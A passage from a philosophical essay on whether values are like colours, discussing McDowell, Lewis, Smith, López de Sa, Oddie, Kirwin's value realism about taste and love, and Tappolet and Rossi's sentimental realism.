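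Patkowski describes two reasons for adding merit to the account. First, we can say roughly what the right conditions are for seeing colours, such as daylight, an unobstructed view and ordinary eyesight, but we have no similar list for judging values. A person can be rested, calm and emotionally normal and still misjudge an act. Second, if causing approval were enough to make something good, whatever most people approved of in ordinary conditions would be good, and nobody could criticise them for approving of it. McDowell's own reason is that we need merit to make sense of our responses. If Ana is afraid to walk on a frozen lake, learning that the ice is thin helps us understand her fear in a way that learning only that a drug caused it would not.

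This addition raises a doubt about whether McDowell still has a dispositional theory. A glass can be disposed to break, but nothing is disposed to merit a response, since it either merits the response or doesn't. In *Response to Dan López de Sa*, McDowell (2006) later combines the ideas of disposition and merit. He says that valuable things do elicit responses, but through our rationality, when we recognise that they give us reason to respond.

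### Is the account circular?

Suppose that Ana's courage is admirable if and only if it merits admiration. To say that it merits admiration seems to mean that there is good reason to admire it, and "good reason" is itself an evaluative expression. Admiration is also hard to describe except as regarding someone as admirable. So this account does not explain what value is without presupposing value.

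McDowell and Wiggins reply that they want to elucidate value by showing how it is connected with other things we understand, not to reduce it to something else. We do learn something from circular accounts. On the usual account of colour, red things are those disposed to look red to normal people in normal conditions. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, points out that this account has "red" on both sides. Yet it makes a substantial claim, that colour is connected with visual experience in a way that squareness is not.

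Yates also distinguishes two kinds of circularity. Suppose we say that a thing is good if suitable people would judge it to be good. The word "good" appears twice, but the second time it describes what those people think, so goodness itself could still be nothing more than a power to produce that thought. An account on which Ben believes it is raining if suitable interpreters would attribute that belief to him is more seriously circular. Attributing a belief is itself a mental act with a content, so the account assumes the kind of fact it was meant to explain.

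A problem remains, because judgements that something is good must have a meaning before they can help to determine what is good, and it is unclear where that meaning would come from. Yates also doubts that we could know a circular formula to be true just by understanding the word "good", although many supporters of such formulas assume that we can.

The reply therefore answers the complaint that the account is empty, but not a sceptic such as Mackie. An account that takes merit for granted can describe what he denied without giving him a reason to accept it. We can say more about fear, because the risk of harm makes fear appropriate, and a toxicologist can measure that risk. It is less obvious what we could say about admiration. *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* considers the common claim that McDowell is an intuitionist, someone who thinks that we simply grasp truths about value. That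 claim becomes more plausible the more his account relies on merit rather than on the comparison with colour.

### Other objections to the comparison

Blackburn, writing in the same volume as McDowell, pointed to a difference in how colours and values depend on other features. Scientists had to discover that a thing's colour depends on the structure of its surface, and someone can use colour words perfectly well without knowing this. But a person who thought that two acts could be alike in every way except that one was wrong would not have understood what wrongness is. This suggests that we don't detect wrongness as we detect redness. This difference counts less against the idea of merit, since if one act merits blame and another does not, something about the acts must explain why.

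Mark Johnston, the Australian philosopher who coined the term "response-dependent", raises a further objection. We ordinarily think that tomatoes are disposed to look red to us because they are red. But if being red *is* being disposed to look red, this means only that they are disposed to look red because they are disposed to look red, which explains nothing. Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied that we may mention the disposition to explain why a tomato looks red to Ben now, as we might say that a glass broke because it was fragile, but that we have to describe the tomato's skin to explain why it has the disposition. Johnston insists that we need an explanation of why the tomato has the disposition if colours are to be things we perceive.

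López de Sa thinks that evaluative properties are in a worse position than colours, since we don't even expect them to explain why we are disposed to respond to things as we do. If we wanted to know why people are disposed to laugh at certain things, we might learn that those things lead us to expect a connection between ideas and then frustrate the expectation. Adding that the things are funny would not help explain the disposition.

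In *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, Cuneo (2001) rejects the comparison with colour, although he considers several of the best-known objections to it inconclusive. He recommends that moral realists treat moral qualities as more like primary qualities. Examples of harm make this attractive. Kicking a dog seems bad because of what happens to the dog, and human disapproval seems to come only afterwards. But anyone who takes this view must again answer Mackie's original challenge and explain why a fact that does not depend on our responses should matter to us.

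Some values may be like primary qualities and others like secondary qualities such as colour. McGinn, in *Primary and Secondary Values*, counts the badness of pain as primary and much of sexual morality as secondary, because it varies with time and place. Dividing values this way is a good idea, but his second group mixes conventions with values that resemble colours. He includes handshakes, which are polite because people have adopted a convention. Tomatoes look red without any convention, and agreeing on a new one would not change how they look. A taste for sweetness is therefore a better example of a secondary value than a rule about handshakes.

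### Pure green and a bitter powder

The comparison so far rests on the false assumption that things look and taste much the same to all normal people. Locke noticed that the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other, and there are also lasting differences in how things look and taste to people whose senses are healthy.

To find out which light someone sees as pure green, an experimenter changes the wavelength until the person sees no trace of blue or yellow in it. People who pass the standard tests of colour vision choose wavelengths from about 490 to 520 nanometres. If Ana's pure green is at 490 and Ben's is at 520, light of 505 nanometres will look slightly yellowish to Ana and slightly bluish to Ben.

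People can differ more in what they taste. In the early 1930s a chemist named Arthur Fox spilled some powdered phenylthiocarbamide (PTC) in his laboratory. A colleague complained of a bitter taste in the air, but Fox could taste nothing. Roughly 70 to 75 per cent of people find PTC bitter, though the share varies between populations, and most others find it almost tasteless. Variants of one taste receptor gene account for much of the difference.

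It would be arbitrary to say that Ana sees the light correctly and Ben does not. Their eyes are equally healthy, and measuring the light's wavelength at 505 nanometres does not settle whether it is bluish. Majority opinion does not settle it either, since the majority could change if one group had more children. The American philosopher Jonathan Cohen concludes from cases like this that colours are relations. The light is yellowish for Ana in these viewing conditions and bluish for Ben in the same conditions. Both see it correctly, and "yellowish" has a missing place, as "delicious" may have.

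The main objection is that colours don't look like relations. A lemon looks yellow all over, and the yellow seems to belong to its skin, independently of anyone looking at it. In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Johnston discusses a stronger claim, which he attributes to Bertrand Russell, that seeing a colour shows us completely what it is. If Russell was right, canary yellow is a simple property of surfaces, and Cohen must be wrong. Cohen's supporters can reply that a relation need not look like one. A suitcase can feel simply heavy, not heavy relative to the lifter's strength, though a stronger person would find it light. Their opponents can also say that either Ana or Ben is right about the light, even if nobody could ever find out which.

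Cohen's view must answer an objection also made to Protagoras's. If the light has a different colour for every perceiver in every condition, it seems nobody can be mistaken about colour. A defender can answer that people usually make claims about more than how things look to them at that moment. If Ben buys a jacket under a shop's yellow lamps and believes it will look brown to his friends in daylight, he can be wrong.

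If Cohen is right about colour, the comparison supports a different conclusion about value from the one McDowell wants. McDowell took colour as his model because a thing can really be red, but on Cohen's view it is really red only for some perceivers. Whether value is relative in the same way depends on whether the object merits a particular response. Someone who can't taste PTC is not making a mistake, because the powder does not merit any particular sensation. Someone who feels nothing at the sight of cruelty seems to be missing something he ought to respond to. Deliciousness is more like the bitterness of PTC, because Ben, who is disgusted by asparagus, does not seem to be failing to give it the enjoyment it merits.

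### Whose responses count?

The accounts above have a common form:

x is valuable if and only if subjects S would respond to x with R in conditions C.

A property is response-dependent if things have it because of how suitable subjects respond, or would respond, in suitable conditions. This definition makes a real claim only if we can describe the subjects, responses and conditions without just picking whichever ones give the right answer. Yates gives an example of a description that fails this test: a thing is square if and only if it would look square to people who can identify shapes correctly by sight, in conditions that allow them to do so. This is true, but only because of how we chose the people and conditions, and we could do the same for any visible property. López de Sa calls such descriptions "whatever-it-takes" specifications and rules them out.

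Smith, Lewis and Johnston tried to fill in the formula in a 1989 symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value*. For David Lewis, R is valuing, and to value something is to desire to desire it. López de Sa uses his own smoking to show how this differs from ordinary desire. He loved cigarettes and often wanted one, but he wanted to stop wanting them, so he did not value smoking. For C, Lewis requires people to imagine the thing as fully and vividly as they can. To find out whether a year alone in a lighthouse has value, Ana would have to imagine the silence and the winter storms as well as the view. She can easily get the answer wrong, so values on Lewis's account are judgement-independent.

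Lewis gives a more unusual answer about S, which he takes to mean everyone if he can. In a passage that Marques (2019) quotes in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*, he starts with all mankind, then retreats to people living now, then to nearly all of them, then to himself and the person he is talking to, and finally to himself alone. He calls the result "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise". Whether value is relative therefore depends on how much people would agree if they imagined things fully, which philosophers can't discover by analysing the word "value".

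Lewis described his theory as "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). In the summary of the reprinted paper, *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) says that the theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, but he denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true.

Marques discusses Andy Egan's objection that neither a wide nor a narrow "we" works. If "we" means everyone, there may be no values, because there may be nothing everyone would value. If it means a smaller group, there will be values-for-us and values-for-them, and people from different groups who seem to disagree will be talking about different things. Marques accepts that they may be, but locates the disagreement in their attitudes. When Ana calls a building beautiful, she also conveys an attitude towards it and invites others to share it.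 If Ben refuses, their attitudes conflict even if both have said something true. This seems right about beauty, though it leaves open whether we take disagreement about cruelty to be only a conflict of attitudes.

Another objection arises even for a single person. Lewis held that once we know what we are disposed to value, no question remains about whether it is valuable. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes someone who cares a great deal about keeping her surroundings spotless but doubts that this has much value. This person seems to understand the word "value". Lewis could reply that she would stop caring if she imagined her life more fully, or that she does not really want to care. But her doubt does not seem to be a prediction about her own psychology.

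The Australian philosopher Michael Smith was concerned with moral rightness in particular, and he wanted S to include every rational creature. If two people disagree about whether Turner or Pollock was the better painter, we are happy to say that their tastes differ. If they disagree about how much justice matters, we think one of them is mistaken and ask for reasons. Smith contrasts this with the love that the people of Leningrad felt for their city during the German siege. They loved Leningrad because they had grown up there, and it would have been absurd for them to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. Smith argues that if our concern for justice were also just a result of our upbringing, someone who cared only for himself would have made no mistake, and we could dislike him but it would be equally absurd to disapprove of him.

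Smith takes this to show that when we say justice *merits* our devotion, we mean that there are considerations in its favour that would move any rational creature. On his account, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, that counts in favour of doing it. Smith compares this with the rule that having a worthwhile end counts in favour of taking the means to it. Hardly anyone finds that rule mysterious, and he sees no reason why the principle about pain couldn't have the same status.

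He admits that it may not. If no such principles are valid, then strictly speaking nothing is right, though we might respond by adopting a more relative notion of rightness. Smith quotes Blackburn, who called the hope of proving nasty people unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy". Lewis thought that counting the valuing of genuine values as part of rationality would not help, because it would only change the label.

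The table shows which choices of S make value relative.

| Whose responses count | Can a thing be valuable relative to Ana and not to Ben? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's | Yes | They no longer contradict each other |
| The speaker's community's | Only if they belong to different communities | A lone reformer may be wrong by definition |
| Those of each person, fully informed | Yes, if they would still differ | Information may not remove cruel desires |
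| All human beings' | No | Perhaps nothing would get the same response from everyone |
| All rational creatures' | No | Reason may not favour any particular response |

The third row is Railton's account of a person's good, in which Lonnie-Plus supplies the response. It shows that making the subjects wiser need not make them agree. Ana and Ben could both know everything relevant and still want different things for themselves, which is harmless when the question is which career would suit each of them. Smith's account avoids relativity only by assuming that full rationality would bring everyone to the same answer about right and wrong. Idealising the conditions does help a reformer, though. Someone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it could have been right about what her neighbours would have valued if they had fully imagined a slave's life.

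### If everyone came to enjoy cruelty

Suppose people changed so much that everyone enjoyed cruelty to animals. They are well informed, imagine the animals' pain vividly, think about it calmly and still approve. The formula would then seem to imply that cruelty is good. Blackburn replies, in a remark Yates quotes, that "it just means that everyone has deteriorated".

The usual reply is to distinguish two readings of "we". In "If the other candidate had won, the mayor would have built the bridge", "the mayor" refers to the other candidate, because the expression is flexible and picks out whoever would have held the office. "The mayor we actually have" is rigid and picks out the same person in every imagined situation. On a flexible reading of "we" in the formula, what has value in an imagined world depends on how the people of that world would respond, whereas on a rigid reading it depends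 on how we would respond as we actually are.

| Imagined change | Flexible reading | Rigid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone comes to enjoy cruelty | Cruelty is good there | Cruelty is still bad there |
| Nobody can taste PTC any more | PTC is no longer bitter | PTC is still bitter, though nobody can taste it |
| *The Simpsons* no longer amuses anyone | It is no longer funny | It is still funny, but nobody gets the joke |

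Most people probably prefer the rigid answer about cruelty and the flexible one about bitterness and humour. They disagree about colour. If surgeons switched everyone's experiences of red and green overnight, some philosophers would say that grass had become red, and others that it was still green but looked red. Yates is willing to say that the colours would change, but is less sure about moral values.

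López de Sa thinks that even "good" is flexible. In his example, a friend tells him a lie that he and people like him would value on reflection. He then imagines a world in which he is much stricter about lying and would not value it, and he judges that the lie is not good in that world. But this is a mild case, and the person lied to is also the person whose attitudes change. It is much less plausible that a victim's torture would stop being bad because the torturers' and onlookers' attitudes had changed.

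A similar point applies to Railton's argument against rigid readings, which Yates summarises. Railton imagines a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed and Ethan are clones who grew up apart and do not know that they are related. They share a taxi with Bill, whom Ed would find it more fulfilling to talk to. A rigid reading tied to our own feelings about family might imply that Ed would do better to talk to Ethan. Railton concludes that "good" resembles "bitter", and that we should speak of what is good for one population or another. This is persuasive if the question is what makes Ed's own life go well. But the fact that something suits the people who respond to it does not make it good for those it harms, such as the animals when a population approves of cruelty to them.

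Rigid readings also solve less of the problem than they seem to. They imply that cruelty would still be bad, but only by making our present responses the standard everywhere. In the notation used earlier, value becomes V(x, us), where "us" always fills the second place as Caesar did in Joyce's example. People who enjoy cruelty could do the same with their own responses and conclude that kindness is bad even in our world, where everyone likes it. Smith makes this complaint about his own earlier view. He can say that he dislikes the possible versions of himself who don't care about justice, but they dislike him too, and the rigid reading gives no reason to side with him.

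Sean Holland adds that if each group's word "good" is tied rigidly to its own responses, the word has a different meaning in each group, so the two groups cannot disagree. Mark LeBar, whose reply Yates finds promising, asks whether the difference in temperament between the groups justifies their different judgements. If it doesn't, at least one group is making a mistake, and its judgements are no threat to ours. If it does, it would be chauvinistic to insist on our own responses. This is sensible advice, but to follow it we have to know which judgements are justified, and we can't work that out from the formula.

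### A dilemma for McDowell

López de Sa used the two readings to argue that McDowell cannot both keep values real and answer Mackie. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, sets out the tension, and his other paper of that year gives the details. López de Sa states the connection with motivation that Mackie found strange as follows:

Necessarily, if something is good, we would desire it after suitable reflection, leaving aside weakness of will.

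On a rigid reading of the formula, kindness is still good in the world where everyone enjoys cruelty. But the people there would not desire kindness however long they reflected, so the connection between goodness and desire is not necessary, and McDowell has failed to explain what puzzled Mackie. On a flexible reading, the connection holds in every world, because nothing is good in a world unless the people there would desire it, so cruelty is good in the world where everyone enjoys it. López de Sa does not call that realism, because he counts a property as real only if it is not flexible.

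His definition is stricter than the minimum sense of "objective" used here. Even a flexible value is judgement-independent, because people can be wrong about what they would desire after full reflection. Someone who wants only that much objectivity can consistently accept the flexible reading. McDowell can't, because he wants to say that some things are valuable, not merely valuable for one group or another.

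McDowell therefore chooses the rigid reading, and answers that López de Sa has misdescribed the connection with motivation. Mackie found it unintelligible that a value should move anyone who *recognised* it, and no sensible person thinks that it must also move people who are blind to it. So the "we" in the statement about motivation must also refer to us as we actually are, including whatever capacities let us recognise value. A world in which we have lost those capacities is not a counterexample. Similarly, McDowell says, the fact that our eyes might not have been sensitive to differences in wavelength does not make colours any less real.

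This is a good answer to the dilemma as López de Sa states it. It would be absurd to say that value must be connected to motivation even in people who could not recognise the value, and Mackie did not need to attack so weak a claim. McDowell also avoids implying that our present opinions must be correct. He says our conception of what is valuable is a work in progress, so "us as we actually are" has to include our ability to improve it.

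But McDowell's answer describes the subjects whose responses count as those with *whatever capacities they need* to recognise value. López de Sa's rules do not allow this whatever-it-takes specification, which is like the one that made the formula about squares trivial. McDowell can accept this, because he never meant to reduce value to responses. But then we can't use the formula to work out who has the capacities, and people who enjoy cruelty could use it to argue that we are the ones who fail to recognise value.

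McDowell would say that they are wrong, and that he does not need to be able to convince them. Being right about something does not guarantee that one can persuade everyone else, and a person may even be blameless for failing to see that an argument is good. McDowell is correct that this does not make truth relative to us, as the history of any science shows. Patkowski nevertheless argues that McDowell's view leads to relativism, because only the responses that a community actually shares can settle what merits a response within it. To answer this, McDowell would need to show that members of a community can discover that their shared responses are mistaken. Colour allows a kind of independent check. A colour-blind person who can't tell two apples apart by sight can use a spectrometer to confirm that they reflect light differently. If Ana tells Ben that he is blind to the value of something,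 it is much less clear what he could use to check.

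## Can feeling or desire reveal a value that other people miss?

On one of the four accounts of the asparagus, the dish really is delicious, but only Ana can tell. Value is then the same for everyone, and people differ only in their ability to detect it. A realist who accepts this account has to explain why some people can detect value that others miss. No instrument registers deliciousness or beauty, so the usual answer is that people detect value by feeling or wanting something.

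The German philosopher Max Scheler defended this answer in a book on ethics published in two parts between 1913 and 1916. He thought that feelings acquaint us with values, which the intellect can no more grasp than the ear can hear colours. He also thought that we can know some general truths about value without checking cases one by one. In *Feeling values*, Hammond (2019) defends a version of this idea by comparing it with our knowledge of colour. We know that nothing is red all over and green all over at the same time, although nobody has inspected every surface and logic alone doesn't rule it out. We know it because we are familiar with red and green. Scheler thought that familiarity with values similarly shows us that some rank higher than others, as beauty ranks above comfort.

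When Hammond asks students why pointless suffering is bad, they give reasons for a while and then say that it just feels that way. They almost never say this when explaining how they know that two plus two is four. Hammond concludes that people treat feeling as a way of finding out how things are. A projectivist would say the students are admitting that they have run out of facts.

Nicolai Hartmann compared values to the objects of mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann*, he thought that both are timeless and only partly discovered, and that some of them may never have an example in the world. But a person's capacity to see values changes with age and maturity, and communities follow different values. Two societies that admire different things may therefore have discovered different parts of the same set of values. If values are like numbers,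 however, it is hard to see how feeling could reveal them, because numbers don't cause feelings.

### Desire as a kind of sight

In 2005 the philosopher Graham Oddie proposed that values do act on us, and that we experience them by wanting things. Chappell (2007), in *Value, Reality and Desire*, a review of Oddie's book of the same name, sets out three claims at the centre of his argument:

1. Values affect us causally, and we can know about them because they do.
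2. Nobody can have knowledge of value without experiences of value, though such experiences are not enough for knowledge.
3. Desires are experiences of value. For Ana to want something is for it to seem good to her.

For Oddie, to desire something is for it to seem good, which is different from believing that it is good. Ana may believe that a film is good because a critic told her so, without wanting to see it. She may also want a cigarette while believing that smoking is bad for her. According to Oddie, a desire moves us to act by its nature, whereas a belief that something is good does not. So he can allow that someone might know about a value and not be moved by it, which Mackie thought impossible for an objective value.

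The distinction also explains why "The film is good, but Ben has no desire to see it" sounds ordinary, while "The film is good, but I have no desire to see it" sounds slightly odd. According to Oddie, people usually base their belief that a thing is good on their own desire for it, so the second speaker seems to lack the usual grounds. The first sentence doesn't raise this doubt because nobody expects a speaker's belief to rest on Ben's desires.

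If desires are experiences of a single world of value, we might expect people who see it properly to want the same things. Part of Oddie's reply is that desires, like perceptions, can be wrong. He also argues that desire, like sight, depends on a person's perspective. Suppose Ana's daughter and a stranger's child have each broken an arm and are in equal pain. Ana is much more anxious for her daughter's pain to stop. For Oddie, the two pains can be equally bad even though her daughter's seems worse from Ana's perspective. He writes that we can then accept impartial value "without condemning as defective or perverse the persistently agent-relative nature of desire". Ana would be mistaken only if she concluded that her daughter's pain was worse in itself.

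The comparison with sight is helpful, but we understand visual perspective much better than its counterpart for value. A lamp post 4 m high and 10 m away looks as tall as a 40 m tower 100 m away, and we can explain why by measuring the heights and distances. To apply the same idea to value, we need to know what plays the part of distance. Family and friendship are plausible candidates, but a racist who cares less about the pain of people unlike him could also say that those people are further away. Most of us would call his attitude a prejudice and Ana's concern for her daughter a legitimate perspective, but we would be relying on a moral judgement to tell them apart, which we don't need in the case of sight.

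### Iago and Satan

Chappell finds the idea of perspective promising but doubts that wanting a thing always goes with experiencing it as good. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago says of Cassio that "He hath a daily beauty in his life / That makes me ugly". (Chappell takes the man to be Othello, but the example works equally well either way.) Iago seems to experience the man's goodness vividly, and he hates him for it.

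Oddie could say that Iago merely believes Cassio is good. That seems wrong, because a mere belief would hardly make Iago feel ugly. Chappell also asks what it would mean to desire a person for his goodness, and why anyone who notices that goodness should desire him. This suggests that desire is too narrow for the role Oddie gives it. We usually admire a person's good character, and Iago's envy may even depend on his seeing what other people admire.

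The other counterexample is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil, be thou my good" and so apparently wants what he experiences as bad. Oddie discusses this line but, as Chappell points out, misattributes it to Iago. Oddie answers that Satan can want what he *believes* to be evil, but not what he *experiences* as evil. On his view, wanting a thing is experiencing it as good, so Satan would have to experience the same thing as both good and evil, which Oddie says comes close to a contradiction. At most, Satan wants some things that are evil and others that are not, and so is in conflict with himself.

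Chappell thinks this is an awkward description of pure malice, and suggests that Oddie retreat to the claim that desiring a thing is *typically* experiencing it as good. This seems sensible, since desire could sometimes mislead us and still be a source of knowledge, as sight is. But if people sometimes desire things because they are bad, Ana can't tell merely from wanting something that it even seems good to her. She also needs to know which kind of desire she has.

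### Four people in one study

Perspective explains why people care about the same thing to different degrees. It is less useful for differences in taste, because Ben has no desire for asparagus at all, rather than a faint one. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin, 2023) offers a realist account of these differences too.

She starts from a point that many realists and their opponents accept. In an example from Mark Schroeder, Ronnie loves dancing and so has a reason to go to a party, while Bradley hates dancing and has a reason to stay away. Neither is mistaken, and it seems proper that they differ. This may suggest that the value of dancing comes from their preferences. Thomas Nagel, who is a realist about much else, says that "one would have to be dotty" to think that value of this personal kind lies in the objects.

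Kirwin thinks the inference fails if there are many kinds of value and people differ in what she calls value-expertise, the ability to notice, understand and engage with values of a particular kind. She uses "expertise" broadly enough to call herself an expert on her own filing system.

Her main illustration is a professor's study, which four people enter in turn:

- The janitor sees that the professor has again thrown a banana skin in with the waste paper.
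- The professor doesn't notice the banana skin, but sees that someone has disturbed the papers on his desk.
- A botanist looks at the windowsill and sees rare orchids from Borneo.
- A detective who is looking for a missing girl smells antiseptic, notices how clean the room is and sees a possible crime scene.

People in the same room can experience it differently without any of them being wrong. Kirwin thinks the same is true of value. One person hears what is good in Beethoven and another hears what is good in the blues. Their abilities may come from accidents such as a musical childhood or unusually sharp hearing, but that doesn't show that what they hear is unreal, just as someone who speaks French only because she grew up in Lyon still speaks French.

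Kirwin also appeals to how it feels when our tastes change. She used to find Mark Rothko's paintings boring. When she came to like them, it seemed to her that they had always had a depth and luminosity she had been unable to see, perhaps because she kept thinking of them as "big red squares". It did not feel as if she had switched from disliking big red squares to liking them. A friend can bring about a change in taste like this, for instance by choosing a piece by Beethoven that suits what you already care about and pointing out moments in it as you listen.

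Kirwin argues that we can experience a change in our tastes as a loss, in answer to the objection that people just flatter themselves that whatever they like now is an improvement. In her twenties she went alone to see strange European films, and now she mostly watches crime dramas. She still thinks the films were good, but she knows it almost as if someone else had told her. She puts the change down to having less patience and intellectual stamina.

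### Are other people's children wonderful?

Kirwin applies the same account to love. Harry Frankfurt wrote that his children are valuable and important to him because he loves them, and that his love is not a response to recognising their value. This view explains why other people's children don't have the same importance for him. But to many people, love feels more like finding something special than making it so.

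Kirwin proposes that human beings in general are wondrous, and that being a parent gives someone an unusually good view of what is wondrous in a few of them. Parents can therefore notice something that really is special in their own children without having to think other parents deluded. On this view, Ana is right about her daughter and her neighbour is right about his son, even though Ana finds the son dull. Parents can still be deluded, as when they find a horrible trait charming.

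This is probably the most convincing use of the theory, since we have independent reasons to believe that people are valuable and that parents know their own children well. If a hospital had given Ana a different baby, she would presumably have loved that child instead. Frankfurt could take this as evidence that love creates the child's value. Kirwin can equally say that Ana would have come to know a different person who was just as worth loving.

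### Ice cream, caviar and haggis

Kirwin also defends realism about flavour, which many philosophers treat as absurd. In the best-known discussion, *Gastronomic Realism*, Loeb (2003) calls the view that some foods are really better than others "highly implausible, even silly". He doesn't mean healthier or better liked, since everyone agrees that there are facts about nutrition and about what people enjoy.

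Loeb, who is not a moral realist, hoped to embarrass moral realists by showing that their arguments support gastronomic realism just as well. They say that moral value seems to be out in the world, and the goodness of a pad Thai seems to be out there too. They explain moral disagreement by ignorance, inexperience and distraction, which can also explain disagreements about food. Loeb's son thought haggis excellent until he learned what was in it, and a gastronomic realist could say that he was a better judge before he knew. Realists also say that a man's bad character can explain what he does, and we might likewise say that an ice-cream maker has never sold a ketchup and onion flavour because it would be awful.

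If the arguments are equally good and realism about flavour is silly, moral realism looks silly too. But Loeb ends up unsure whether to draw this conclusion, because the parallel might instead show that realism about flavour is more defensible than he first thought.

Kirwin suggests two reasons why realism about ice cream sounds sillier than it is. First, ice cream hardly matters, so we rarely care whether anyone is right about it. Realism seems less silly when we compare a Mozart sonata with the theme tune of *Peppa Pig*. Second, we have little to say about why we like a flavour, so the liking seems like a brute fact about us. With whisky, by contrast, people learn words such as "peaty" and "smoky" as they learn to enjoy it.

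Kirwin's more important argument is that a realist needn't accuse anyone of a mistake. Peanut-butter-cup ice cream, her favourite, is good, and so is vanilla, in a different way. Someone who prefers vanilla is not denying that peanut butter cup is good, and there may be no fact about which is better. Someone who dislikes all ice cream is missing something, but so is a colour-blind person, who is not thereby wrong about colour and has no obligation to see red. *why i believe in objective tastiness*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, defends a less forgiving realism, on which anyone who denies that a ripe peach in August is delicious is as mistaken as someone who thinks that 7 × 8 = 54. Kirwin's position is more plausible because it explains why nobody reproaches people for disliking peaches.

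But we do reproach people who see nothing wrong with cruelty. Kirwin suggests that moral values may be exactly those for which it makes sense to speak of mistakes and blame. Hartmann had a related idea, distinguishing the strength of a value from its height. Violating a strong value is serious, while fulfilling a high one earns great merit. We despise people for being untrustworthy, but not for failing to be heroes. If the value of a Rothko is high but weak, it is unfortunate to miss it, but not blameworthy.

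Loeb makes a further point that is harder for a realist about flavour to answer. Suppose that some foods really are better than others, and that one of the best tastes awful to you however often you try it. It would be strange to go on eating it for the sake of its goodness. Even if gastronomic realism is true, then, you can sensibly ignore it and eat what you enjoy. (Loeb thinks that people face a similar choice about whether to live by moral values, which is much more controversial.)

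Kirwin would agree that Ben should order something else, since she thinks people's reasons depend partly on what they can appreciate. Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he can see what is good about dancing. His reason depends on his liking for dancing, but the value that ultimately supports it does not. This position is consistent, but it means that a person deciding what to eat needs to know which foods are good *and accessible to him*, which is a relation between the food and the person. For choosing dinner, the relational view supports the same advice with fewer assumptions.

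### Is disgust like colour-blindness?

The comparison with colour-blindness works for people who are indifferent to asparagus, because they lack an experience that others have, like someone who cannot distinguish red from green. But Ben is disgusted by asparagus, so he has a strong experience of his own. If liking reveals that a food is good, disgust should reveal that it is bad. Either Ben's disgust is misleading, and he has made something like a mistake after all, or the asparagus really is bad in some way.

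Kirwin's discussion of opera suggests how she could take the second option. Tolstoy described an opera rehearsal as a repulsive sight, with exhausted performers, shouting at underlings and a dancing master who earned more in a month than ten labourers did in a year. Kirwin thinks opera is both good and bad, so Tolstoy was wrong to deny its value but right about much of what he saw. She suspects that learning to love opera would weaken her socialist commitments, so that nobody could fully see both the good and the bad in it at once. In that case, some differences between people would remain even if everyone had unlimited time to learn.

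Asparagus might likewise be delicious in one way and disgusting in another. If W stands for disgustingness, the realist can say both V(d) and W(d) without contradiction, and add that Ana detects one quality and Ben the other. But Tolstoy could point to the tired performers, and anyone could go and look at them. Ben can point only to the taste, which Ana may also perceive and like.

The number of such qualities would also grow quickly. Vultures seem to enjoy rotting meat. A realist about flavour would have to say either that they are deluded or that carrion has a gastronomic value that people cannot detect. The same choice would arise for every substance that some creature enjoys. A simpler explanation is that carrion tastes good to vultures because of what it contains and how their senses work.

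### Could any preference count as expertise?

Kirwin denies that her theory allows just anything to be valuable. The four visitors saw different things, but all of those things were really in the study. A student who came in and saw small pink elephants dancing among the orchids would be hallucinating, not using expertise that the others lacked.

That is the right thing for a realist to say, but we know that there are no elephants in the study because we can check. Anyone can look in the wastepaper basket, and a botanist can identify an orchid from its flowers. Checking an alleged value is harder. A whisky drinker can show in a blind tasting that she can tell a smoky whisky from a sweet one. This shows that she detects flavours, but not that she detects how good they are, because someone else could pass the same test and dislike every glass.

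The feeling of finally understanding something does not show that someone has discovered a real value either. A recruit to a violent gang might say that he used to be squeamish and has now learned what is good about a beating. Kirwin would presumably call this a pink elephant, and she would be right, but she would have to rely on what we already believe about violence. Her model explains how people could differ if we already know roughly which things are valuable, but it helps little in deciding whether a new enthusiasm is an insight or an illusion.

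### Emotional concepts and objective facts

Tappolet and Rossi say more about how we can check our feelings. They develop their view, sentimental realism, in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism* (2016). They hold that our evaluative *concepts* depend on responses, so nobody could fully grasp the concept of the admirable without understanding admiration. But they also hold that evaluative *facts* do not depend on responses or on anything else we think or feel, which makes those facts mind-independent in the terms used here.

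An example from outside ethics shows how these claims fit together, though they can seem to conflict. Suppose that people can identify a certain kind of rock only as the kind that makes a compass needle swing. Their concept of the rock depends on compasses, but the rock was magnetic long before anyone made a compass, and it would have been magnetic even if nobody ever had.

Tappolet and Rossi connect the concept and the emotion like this:

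x is admirable if and only if admiration is an appropriate response to x.

The formula resembles the accounts of value that we compared with colour, but Tappolet and Rossi understand "appropriate" differently from philosophers who explain value by our responses. They mean that the emotion represents its object correctly. Admiration for Ana's courage is appropriate because she really is admirable, just as seeing a ball as round is correct because the ball is round. (McDowell, by contrast, doesn't think we can make sense of a value independently of the response it merits.)

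They admit that the formula is circular. It is meant to explain how we find out about value, since when we wonder whether someone is admirable, we have nothing more basic to consult than our admiration. This is plausible if emotions are a kind of perception, and Rossi and Tappolet mention three similarities between the two. There is something it is like to feel an emotion, as there is to see a colour. We cannot decide to have either experience. And both can persist against our better judgement, as when someone fears house spiders despite knowing they are harmless. Since perceiving something does not require a concept of it, the theory also allows that babies and animals feel fear.

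If emotions are perceptions, they can justify beliefs in the way perceptions do. Suppose that Ana admires a new colleague. According to Rossi and Tappolet, this justifies her in believing that he is admirable, as long as she has no reason to distrust her admiration, such as realising that he has been flattering her. To *know* that he is admirable, she must also be free of anything that distorts her response, whether or not she would notice it. People find out what distorts their responses by comparing their own feelings at different times and comparing them with other people's. Hume called this taking up a general point of view.

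When Ana tells Ben that he is blind to a value, he can use this method to ask whether he was tired or prejudiced, try again later and consult others. But the method is best at finding biases that some people have and others lack. It would not reveal a distortion that everybody shared. It also may not show whose view is distorted if Ben and Ana are both calm and experienced and still disagree.

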